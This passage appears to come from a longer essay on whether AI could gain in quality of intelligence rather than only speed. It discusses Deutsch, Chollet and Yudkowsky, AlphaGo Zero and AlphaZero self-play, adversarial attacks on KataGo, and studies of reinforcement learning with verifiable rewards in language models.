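Both explanations seem to be needed. The apes raised around people in the experiment did not absorb human culture, so the brain matters. People with brains much like today's made stone tools for most of their history, so accumulated knowledge matters too. The change in the brain was a gain in quality, whereas the later progress from stone tools to quantum mechanics came from roughly the same kind of brain with more time, more people and better organisation, although no individual could have made that progress in a lifetime.

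Two limits on the evolution of the human brain do not apply to AI in the same form. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, which probably limited the brain's size, but a data centre can use far more power than a body can supply. Genes also change slowly, whereas engineers can change a program in minutes. Human culture has not reached a plateau.

### Three ways to improve

Genewein and colleagues draw three mechanisms from this history and look for a counterpart of each in AI.

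Genetic evolution changed the design of the brain, and the equivalent for an AI is a change to its code or hardware. A system's design determines how intelligent it could become with ideal data and enough computing, and how efficiently it uses the data and computing it gets. A new design could therefore improve quality as well as speed. Genewein and colleagues think such changes could matter much more for AI than they have for humans since *Homo sapiens* appeared, because an AI can change its own code quickly and in fine detail.

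Cultural evolution changed what people knew without changing the brain's design. An AI can likewise produce proofs, software tools, simulations or notes that save it or its successors from repeating the same thinking, and developers can train the next model on them. Human knowledge has to pass through speech and writing, and every child starts again almost from nothing, but developers can copy an AI with everything it has learned. AIs of the same design can also share the numerical adjustments that learning makes to them. Genewein and colleagues consider it plausible that the culture of superintelligent AIs would eventually evolve much faster than human culture.

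Cooperation let people specialise. Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for his food, even with every relevant book at hand. Specialisation makes a group more efficient, and the resources it saves can support a larger group with more specialists. In today's groups of AIs, though, the specialists are often the same general model with different instructions, and the group benefits mostly from working in parallel. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether specialisation will matter much for AI.

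Humanity's rise over the past few thousand years came almost entirely from knowledge and cooperation. If AI advanced only in those ways, it could transform the world while each copy remained about as intelligent as the first.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch denies that any mind could surpass the human one except in speed and memory. He argues that thinking is a form of computation and that a computer with a universal set of basic operations can carry out any computation that another computer can. The human brain is such a computer, so it can think anything an AGI can if it has enough time and memory, and technology can supply more of both.

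This argument concerns the brain's hardware. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *David Deutsch*, Deutsch also discussed its software, the ideas and methods that the brain runs. He holds that people are universal explainers, meaning that no explanation is inherently beyond them. The astronomer Martin Rees disagrees. He thinks that extraterrestrials might understand something that people never could, because their brains would be adapted to it, just as apes cannot understand quantum mechanics. Deutsch replied that any special piece of brain must work by exchanging electrical and chemical signals with the rest. An artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job, so a person who lacked that piece could be given the device instead.

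Patel asked how this fits with the differences between people. By his figures, more than a fifth of American adults are at the lowest level of a literacy survey and cannot reliably add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have invented quantum computing, as Deutsch did. Deutsch answered that so many people are affected that the cause must be software, meaning what they have learned and want to learn. Patel then pointed out that identical twins who grow up in different families have very similar IQ scores. Deutsch suggested that adults might respond to some unmeasured trait that the twins share. This is possible, but he had no candidate for the trait.

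### What universality leaves out

Universality concerns what a machine can compute eventually, but the computation can take an enormous amount of time. A clerk working through a program by hand, at one step per second and without sleeping, would need almost 32 years for a billion steps. An ordinary computer can finish them in a second, and an hour of its work would take the clerk about 114,000 years.

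A comment in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that a truly universal computer needs unlimited memory, which no brain has. Limited memory also limits which theories a person can hold in mind, so a difference in the amount of memory can become a difference in kind.

Deutsch's view of apes raises a more serious difficulty. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired it in enough detail. If so, apes already have nearly adequate hardware but lack the program, and brains capable of running a human mind can go millions of years without discovering arithmetic. The universality of the human brain therefore doesn't prove that the human program is the best one, or that no other program could discover things that would take people millions of years to find.

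Deutsch could answer that the ability to create explanations is all or nothing, so apes lack it and people have it in full. Patel tested this idea with the example of a cat that opens a door by jumping onto the handle, which looks like a small act of creativity. Deutsch attributed it to a very sophisticated program in the cat's genes. If he is right, another mind could surpass ours only by explaining faster. If creativity comes in degrees, people may have more of it than cats, and another mind could have more than people. This seems to be the central question, and the theory of computation doesn't settle it.

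Deutsch has a better answer to the objection about resources. He has never denied that minds differ in speed and memory, but he says people can use whatever technology makes an AI faster to speed up their own thinking, as they have used writing and tallying for thousands of years. A clever method is also knowledge, which the AI can pass on. Once someone has found the shortcut of marking the reachable totals, for example, anyone can learn it and stop trying every selection. On this view, an AI might reach an idea first, but people could always come to understand it.

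This is a strong reply to Rees, and I can see no good argument that any idea must remain closed to people forever.

Nobody yet knows how to make a brain run a thousand times faster, and Patel doubted that people could expand their speed and memory easily or without limit. A person who did expand them would no longer be a good example of what unaided human minds can do. Deutsch may be right that people could eventually follow any explanation, but an AI could still achieve a gain in quality, which requires only that the older mind would fail to do the same work in any practical amount of time.

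### Chollet and Yudkowsky on the environment

Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes the summary of an essay by the AI researcher François Chollet against the intelligence explosion. Chollet argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because a brain works only as part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture. He also argues that human intelligence is mostly stored in civilisation, and that the environment currently limits what people achieve more than their brains do. If so, an AI that improved only its own "brain" would soon be limited by something else. In the AI Podcast Clips interview *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet added that the idea of an explosion relies on a definition of intelligence that its supporters leave implicit.

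In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky argued that large gaps in cognitive ability go with large gaps in the power to shape the environment. For example, people who don't know how temperature and pressure are related can watch a device that uses this relation and still not understand the result. Yudkowsky thinks the gap between a human and a chimpanzee is of the same kind but much larger. On this view, the environment is partly a product of intelligence, so a more capable mind could remove some of the obstacles Chollet describes.

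Prehistoric and modern people have had similar brains but achieved vastly different things, which supports Chollet's claim that culture is the bottleneck. But Herrmann and colleagues' apes lived among humans and did not learn to do what humans do. A richer environment therefore helps only a brain that can use it, which supports Yudkowsky. Chollet's argument also applies less to an AI that starts with access to most of what humanity has written. It still applies where progress depends on slow experiments or new factories. A more intelligent AI might need fewer experiments, but it would have to wait for their results.

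### Is there a single scale to climb?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that there is no single scale on which a mind could rank above the human one. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. Because there are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weight them, one model might give a system an intelligence score of 3.56 while an equally plausible model gives it a very different score.

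Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to remain "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others. They give the example of image-recognition programs, which can mistake one object for another after a change too small for a person to notice. Experiments have found, however, that the programs are responding consistently to real features of the image that people don't see. A bizarre mistake therefore doesn't prove that a system is unintelligent, just as optical illusions don't prove that humans are unintelligent. A high IQ score also doesn't show that an AI has the other abilities that people with high scores tend to have.

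The lack of a scale is a bigger problem for predictions of a thousandfold rise in intelligence than for the idea of superintelligence. If one system does better than another at nearly every task, it is more capable under almost any reasonable weighting, so nobody has to choose one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that AI will reach this position, because they expect people to keep some advantages for as long as their minds and AI's work differently. That prediction doesn't follow from the lack of a scale. Different designs make different strengths likely, but one design could still be better at almost everything. As Chalmers pointed out, self-improvement needs only one ability that can increase itself, so even a very uneven AI could improve a great deal if AI research were among its strengths.

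Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the machine learning pioneer Yann LeCun, go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) and deny that human intelligence is general at all. They argue that evolution made people good at what survival required, and that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but modern programs play far better and are not especially hard to write, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

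Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that the brain is general in Deutsch's sense, since with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if this is true, real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose judging AI by how quickly it learns new tasks, and they expect specialized systems to do better. With limited resources, a system that only predicts protein structures should outperform one that must also learn to fold laundry. This is plausible for tasks that have little in common. However, they acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share underlying structure, as many branches of science and engineering do. They also suggest combining specialists into larger systems,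 and a large enough combination might meet Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence.

Their argument therefore counts more against a single all-purpose mind than against superhuman ability. If human abilities cover only a small part of what is possible, there should be many tasks on which a machine can far outperform the best person, as machines already do in chess.

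## Game programs that learned by playing themselves

The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on knowledge that people had written into it. Twenty years later, the AI company DeepMind built programs that reached a superhuman level by training on games against themselves. They are probably the clearest case of AI improving round after round until it was far above the human level, although only at board games.

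DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, had only the rules and started with random moves, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. AlphaZero then applied a more general version of the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

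### How the loop works

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a board position and immediately returns a probability for every possible move, along with an estimate of the current player's chance of winning.

The search uses these guesses to look ahead. During training it ran 1,600 simulations before each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of possible moves, always taking the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average estimate for the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1+N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the simulations have tried it. The search therefore begins with moves to which the network gives high probabilities, but turns to others if those lead to bad positions. When a simulation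 reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search adds that estimate to the average for each move that led there.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60 percent and move B only 10 percent. A looks good at first but loses a group of stones six moves later, so the search tries A 400 times and B 1,100 times. The program will then probably play B.

When the game is over, the rules determine who won. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates of who will win come closer to the actual result. In similar positions, the network will then favour the move the search chose, even without searching. In the next games, the search starts from these better guesses and finds still better moves, which become the network's new targets.

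After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100 games to 0, even though the older program used 48 of Google's AI chips and AlphaGo Zero used four.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was greedily capturing stones, like a beginner. After 19 hours, its play showed the fundamentals of territory and keeping groups of stones alive. It discovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, says this progression reminds Go players of discovering the same sequences themselves. But human beginners learn early about "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, while AlphaGo Zero mastered them only much later.

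DeepMind also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate human experts. That network predicted professionals' moves more accurately, but AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself, was beating it within 24 hours of training. Imitating people seems to have limited how well the network played.

Part of the lead over the older AlphaGo came not from self-play but from two improvements that people made to the network design. In a separate test, Silver and colleagues trained old and new designs on the same set of games. A newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more.

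### Better judgement or more search

The table gives Elo ratings for several versions of AlphaGo, with and without search. A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The first rating comes from *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026), which describes a newer self-taught program, and the others come from Silver and colleagues.

| Program | Search before each move | Elo rating |
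|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, network alone | No | About 2,200 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo, 2015 version | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days of training | Yes | 5,185 |

Search adds 2,130 rating points to AlphaGo Zero's network, which counts as a speed gain because it comes from thinking time. The top human professionals are rated around 3,600 to 3,800, so the network alone was probably below them. Comparisons between programs and people are rough, though. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used two methods to estimate the human rating of AlphaZero with 800 simulations per move, and got 3,813 and 3,174.

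Neither network in the first two rows searches, so thinking time can't explain the gap of about 855 points between them. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was also nearly as strong as the 2015 AlphaGo, which used search and had beaten the European champion. Training had enabled the network to judge immediately much of what had previously required search.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far more search can substitute for more training in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks, ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and had saved versions of them play one another. On the largest board, a network with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth of the test-time compute to reach the same rating.

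A less trained network could therefore catch up by searching longer, so a tenfold increase in training brought only a speed gain, if the test is whether extra time can make up the difference. But the extra search required multiplies with each tenfold increase. After five of them, the original network would need about 760,000 times as much search, and a move that took one minute would take almost a year and a half. This extrapolates well beyond the experiment, in which the search covered between 1 and 512 positions. Jones also found that each network's rating followed an S-shaped curve as its search grew, so a weak network might stop improving before it caught up. Many steps that each look like a gain in speed can apparently add up to a gain in quality.

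Jones saw no sudden jumps in strength that might have marked a key insight. A Hex program with twice its opponent's computing power won about two thirds of their games. A player would win just as often in a game where both players draw random numbers, the highest number wins, and that player draws twice as many. Jones says the similarity may be a coincidence. If it isn't, a stronger Hex program may have more strategies to choose from rather than a different kind of understanding.

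Go programs now need less search to play at a superhuman level. Wang and colleagues estimated that AlphaZero, with 800 simulations per move, was at best slightly superhuman. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the superhuman threshold for KataGo, an open-source program that also learns by self-play, at 64 simulations per move.

### AlphaZero with less time than its opponent

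Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, examined about 60 million positions per second and judged them by features people had designed. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 per second. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, with three hours per player in each game, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, according to Silver, Hubert and colleagues in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

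AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, while examining only about one ten-thousandth as many positions. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018) reports that Stockfish outscored AlphaZero once it had 30 times as long to think. AlphaZero won 46 percent of its games against the shogi champion Elmo with a hundredth of Elmo's time.

The position counts exaggerate the difference in efficiency, because AlphaZero does much more calculation for each position. It also ran on specialised chips that Stockfish could not use, so equal time did not mean equal computing. An earlier experiment avoids part of this problem by comparing each program with itself at different thinking times. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero's rating rose more than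 Stockfish's when both had longer to think. Within the range tested, giving both programs more time would therefore not have let Stockfish catch up.

### Chess ideas that world champions lacked

AlphaZero's chess knowledge overlaps a good deal with people's. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many human concepts emerged in its network during training, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for knowledge that people did not have and tried to teach it to four grandmasters.

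They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose in a position with worse lines that it had rejected. They then looked for a simple pattern in the network's internal activity that was stronger at each step of the chosen line. They treated such a pattern as a candidate concept because it might represent the idea behind the plan.

To see whether a concept could be taught, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This process ruled out 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts. For the rest, training on a few positions taught the earlier version as much as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training would have.

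Next they compared the network's representations of AlphaZero's games with its representations of games by human grandmasters. They kept only the concepts that AlphaZero's games explained better than the human games did, which eliminated another 27.1 percent.

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

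| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the position of Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost.

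Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Four people are a very small sample, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves. Every participant studied the solutions, so the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who only practised.

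The study is still the most direct evidence here of machine knowledge that people lacked. World champions missed three quarters of the moves at first, and one of them described an idea as "not natural". People had played chess for centuries without adopting these ideas, while AlphaZero trained for nine hours, though on thousands of chips. People might eventually have found the ideas with more time. The champions improved after seeing a few examples, which fits Deutsch's view that people can come to understand what an AI finds first.

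More recent work suggests that such differences are not unique to AlphaZero. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in its deeper layers. The deeper layers may contain new ideas, or familiar ones in a form that is harder to detect.

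### Why the loop worked and where it stopped

The search can correct the network because the rules of a game are exact. If a simulation finds that a move loses a piece, the move does lose it in that line of play. The rules also determine the result of every finished game without error. A network that overrates a type of position will keep losing from it, and the losses will lower its estimates.

Only computing power limited how much the programs could practice. In its 40-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games, or about eight per second. Because it played itself, its opponent improved at the same rate and the games never became too easy. Developers who applied the method to language models lacked some of these advantages.

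Some of the programs stopped improving because they had little left to learn. In Jones's experiments, the best networks played small-board Hex as well as a program that plays it perfectly. In chess, 839 of the 1,000 games between AlphaZero and Stockfish were draws. Experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw, so even a much stronger program might not win many more games.

Network size may have limited how strong the Go programs became. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, point out that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero improved very little late in training. They calculate that networks up to a hundred times as large could have reached higher ratings for the same training time, if the pattern they found in two simpler games also holds for Go, chess and shogi. Self-play could not enlarge the networks, because people had fixed their size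 and design and self-play adjusted only the numbers inside them.

People have also improved how these programs train. AlphaZero starts every game from the opening position, which is inefficient when games are long. KataGo and a later method called Go-Exploit start some games from selected positions instead. Go-Exploit learned from fewer examples than AlphaZero and played better in Connect Four and small-board Go, according to *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026).

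These programs became skilled only at the games they trained on. DeepMind trained separate copies of AlphaZero for chess, shogi and Go, and *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) reports the criticism that the system could not handle even a variant of a game without further training. Training on Go rewarded only winning and did not teach the program to design a better learning method. Genewein and colleagues do not count AlphaGo as a superintelligence because it is superhuman in only one domain.

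### Superhuman programs that lose to strange strategies

Even within Go, these programs have a serious weakness. Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring around a group of the attacker's stones, then captures the whole ring because KataGo misjudges how safe the ring is. This worked in 97 percent of games against a 2022 version that ran 4,096 simulations per move. Human experts can copy the trick, and the defense is easy to explain to a novice.

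In response, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions that contained such rings. The new versions defended well against the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues trained other attackers. One beat the December 2023 version in 91 percent of games, at 512 simulations per move, by leading it to give away two stones for nothing. Training this attacker took 6 percent as much computing as training KataGo had. Another used a larger ring and won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version running 65,536 simulations per move. Even that much search, about a thousand times the superhuman threshold, did not remove the weakness.

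Tseng and colleagues also tried two defences of their own. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The resulting program could beat all the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker with less than 5 percent as much training won 81 percent of games against it at 512 simulations per move. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a design originally developed for images, but the new program also lost to ring attacks. The defences did make some attacks less reliable and require more computation, especially when the defending program searched more.

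These losses limit what the ratings can show, because an average over ordinary games hides such failures. Elo assumes that a player who beats a champion should also beat everyone the champion beats. The attackers play a weak strategy that a human can easily counter, yet they defeat a program that is far better than any human at ordinary Go.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely cause. A program that plays only against itself always faces an opponent that is equally strong and judges positions the same way. If neither side ever tries to capture a ring, neither loses a game by misjudging one, and millions more games may not correct the mistake.

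## Language models trained on their own answers

AlphaZero could learn from its own games because the rules always determined who had won. Developers of language models use a similar method wherever a program can check the answer, mainly in mathematics and programming. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), drove much of the progress in reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR enables a model to solve new problems or only helps it find solutions it could already have produced.

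### How the training works

A base model has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In RLVR, the developer gives it a problem with a known answer and has it write several solutions, often 8 or 16. The solutions differ because the model chooses each token partly at random. A checker compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code on tests, and scores the solution 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the tokens in successful solutions more probable and those in failed solutions less probable.

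GRPO, a common version of the method, weights each adjustment by (r − m)/s, where r is the solution's score, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for all attempts at that problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one succeeds, its weight is about +2.6, so a rare success has a large effect.

If all eight fail, every score equals the average and every weight is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from the problem. Self-play in Go doesn't have this difficulty, because every game has a winner, even when both sides play at random. A language model has to reach a correct answer by itself before RLVR can reinforce it.

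### Base models with many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models without reinforcement learning could catch up with models trained by it if they had more attempts. It measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

The RLVR-trained models did better than their base models with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised the first-attempt success rate from 26.1 to 42.5 percent but lowered the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts.

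A model given many attempts may also guess the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) makes this objection, and reports that trained models do better than base models at every number of attempts if the reasoning has to be correct as well as the answer. Yue and colleagues had read solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that the base model solved on fewer than 5 percent of its attempts, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. These samples are small, but guessing can hardly explain the programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

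### What a 2 percent chance is worth

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A base model with a 2 percent chance per attempt therefore has about a 99.4 percent chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts.

| Chance per attempt | Chance of a solution within 256 attempts | Attempts needed for a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|
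| 2% | 99.4% | 60 |
| 0.1% | 23% | About 1,200 |
| 0.001% | 0.3% | About 120,000 |
| 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

A model that solves a problem on 2 percent of first attempts needs about 60 attempts to have a 70 percent chance of solving it. Training that raises the first-attempt rate to 70 percent saves nearly all of those attempts, which is mainly a gain in speed. If the rate started at 0.001 percent, reaching 70 percent would save about 120,000 attempts, and whether that counts as a gain in quality depends on how many attempts are practical. If the chance is exactly zero, more attempts never help, and the model needs something new. But an experiment can't distinguish a zero chance from a very small one. Even a problem that the model has a 1 percent chance of solving on each attempt goes unsolved in 256 attempts about 8 percent of the time.

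The 60 attempts can replace training only if something can pick out the correct one. A checker can do this for a program that has tests, but someone who asks a question with no known answer would have no way to choose among the 60 replies. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried a method that needs no checker, using extra computing to revise a small base model's answers towards ones that the model itself rated as more probable. This raised accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 71.1 to 73.5 percent, while RLVR raised it to 84.4. The method brought no consistent gain on harder problems. Where no checker is available, RLVR therefore seems to provide something that this kind of extra computing does not.

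Gains in reliability also compound over a long task. A model that gets each step right half the time completes a 20-step solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the rate to 95 percent per step, it succeeds 36 percent of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR produces new abilities by making the model more reliable at steps it can already do. As in the Hex experiments, many small speed gains could then add up to a gain in quality.

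### What changes inside the model

Several studies from 2026 suggest that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes little in small models. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. When they gave the original model 64 attempts at each problem, it solved all 29.

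They also looked for patterns of internal activity that training had strengthened in another small model. Most of these patterns concerned layout, such as starting a new step or marking the final answer. When they artificially strengthened the patterns in the untrained model, its score rose from 5.0 to 19.2 percent, about the same as the trained model's 17.5. This score counted an answer only if it was in the required format, so much of the apparent progress was in presenting answers the model could already work out. But after another 2,000 steps of training, accuracy regardless of format had risen from 30.0 to 40.8 percent.

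Zhang and colleagues compared a base model with its trained version on 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. Training raised first-attempt accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. This changed only about 4 percent of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4 percent, achieving 90.5 percent of the gain from training. Just making the base model begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model usually did, achieved 35 percent of the gain. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) similarly reports that setting the first two tokens can bring a base model close to its trained version.

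The opening word adds no mathematical knowledge, so that part of the gain must come from abilities the base model already had. The other substitutions are harder to interpret. There are few of them, but choosing where to make them and which token to use takes knowledge, which in this experiment came from the trained model. Similarly, a chess player who received advice on only two moves might play much better, but giving that advice would still require skill.

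### Problems the base model never solved

The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues was ProRL, a project that continued the training for much longer. Du and colleagues cite it as evidence that prolonged training can expand the range of problems a model solves, but ProRL's training also reached a plateau. *BroRL* (2025) describes further training of a ProRL model that had already completed 3,000 steps. With 16 attempts per problem, the model's mathematics score was 62.08 after 56 more hours and 62.02 after 134, and its score on a set of reasoning puzzles fell slightly.

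Making more attempts at each problem started the improvement again, probably because it gave the model more correct solutions to learn from. If a model has a 0.1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 16 attempts will produce at least one correct solution only 1.6 percent of the time, while 500 attempts will do so 39 percent of the time. The plateau therefore came partly from how the developers searched for solutions, and more computing could raise it.

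Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 can hide real progress. They found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable. They attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve, which makes its most common solutions even more frequent and crowds out rarer ones that other problems may need.

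To remedy this, Chen and colleagues concentrate training on problems that the model fails in all eight attempts. The model learns nothing from these problems under GRPO, which subtracts the average score, so they score each failure −1 and skip the subtraction. Training then makes the failed solutions less probable and other solutions more probable. The table gives the share of problems solved in one attempt and in 256.

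| Test | Attempts | Base model | GRPO | Training focused on unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| MATH-500 | 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 7.4% | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 53.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

The rise from 53.3 to 63.3 percent on AIME looks like a real expansion, but it amounts to only three problems because the test has 30. On the other three tests, the new method solved almost exactly as many problems in 256 attempts as the base model did. The method seems better at preventing losses than at adding new solutions.

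In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) ran a cleaner test by controlling what each model had learned beforehand. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying them in that order turns 40712 into 07124 and then 37124. The models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that required combining them, even with 64 attempts per problem.

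RLVR left two of the three models at zero. The third rose to 48 percent on the first attempt, but it had already solved 6 of 2,000 training problems before RLVR, at least once in 64 attempts at each. When Qu showed one of the unsuccessful models 100 worked examples of combinations before RLVR, it solved 6 percent of the test problems on the first attempt and 18 percent within 64 attempts. RLVR then raised these figures to 45 and 48 percent. The rise from 18 to 48 percent is more than a gain in speed, at least as measured with 64 attempts. Training on rare successes had taught the model a skill that also worked on problems it had never solved, but the training needed some successes to start from.

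A more informative evaluator can help a model start learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a behaviour that a small model produced about 0.5 percent of the time. All-or-nothing scoring failed to teach it, but partial credit raised the rate to nearly 50 percent.

Worked solutions from another model also help. Cai and colleagues used solutions to 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what a model could solve, then applied RLVR, and repeated this for three rounds. Across five models, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Yue and colleagues likewise found that learning from a stronger model's solutions expanded the range of problems a model could solve. The most capable AI in a field would have no stronger model to learn from.

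Ordinary RLVR seems mostly to make small models faster, and to somewhat expand the range of problems they can solve when it runs for long enough and the model occasionally succeeds. None of these experiments used a leading company's largest model. A more capable base model would have some chance of success on many more problems, so RLVR would have more correct answers to reinforce.

### Training on unchecked answers

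RLVR also partly addresses the shortage of training data. Developers may run out of high-quality human text, but Genewein and colleagues think AIs could overcome this relatively smoothly by training on data from their own interactions with simulations and the real world. Whether this data helps depends on how it is filtered.

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to model collapse, which happens when each model simply trains on the previous one's output. Rare kinds of text disappear first, and errors build up. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) shows with a simple calculation how the losses arise. If each generation produces N samples and the next generation copies their frequencies exactly, the probability that two random outputs differ falls, on average, by a fraction 1/N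 per generation. When N is 100, a kind of answer that makes up 1 percent of the output has a 37 percent chance of being missing from the next sample, after which no later generation can bring it back.

Real training doesn't just copy how often a model gives each answer, and collapse isn't inevitable. Developers can keep the original human data in the mix, correct the model's output, or keep only the answers that pass a check. A checker prevents wrong answers from accumulating by rejecting them however often the model produces them, but it doesn't preserve variety. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that a model can lose rare correct solutions to borderline problems during training, even though the checker would have accepted them.

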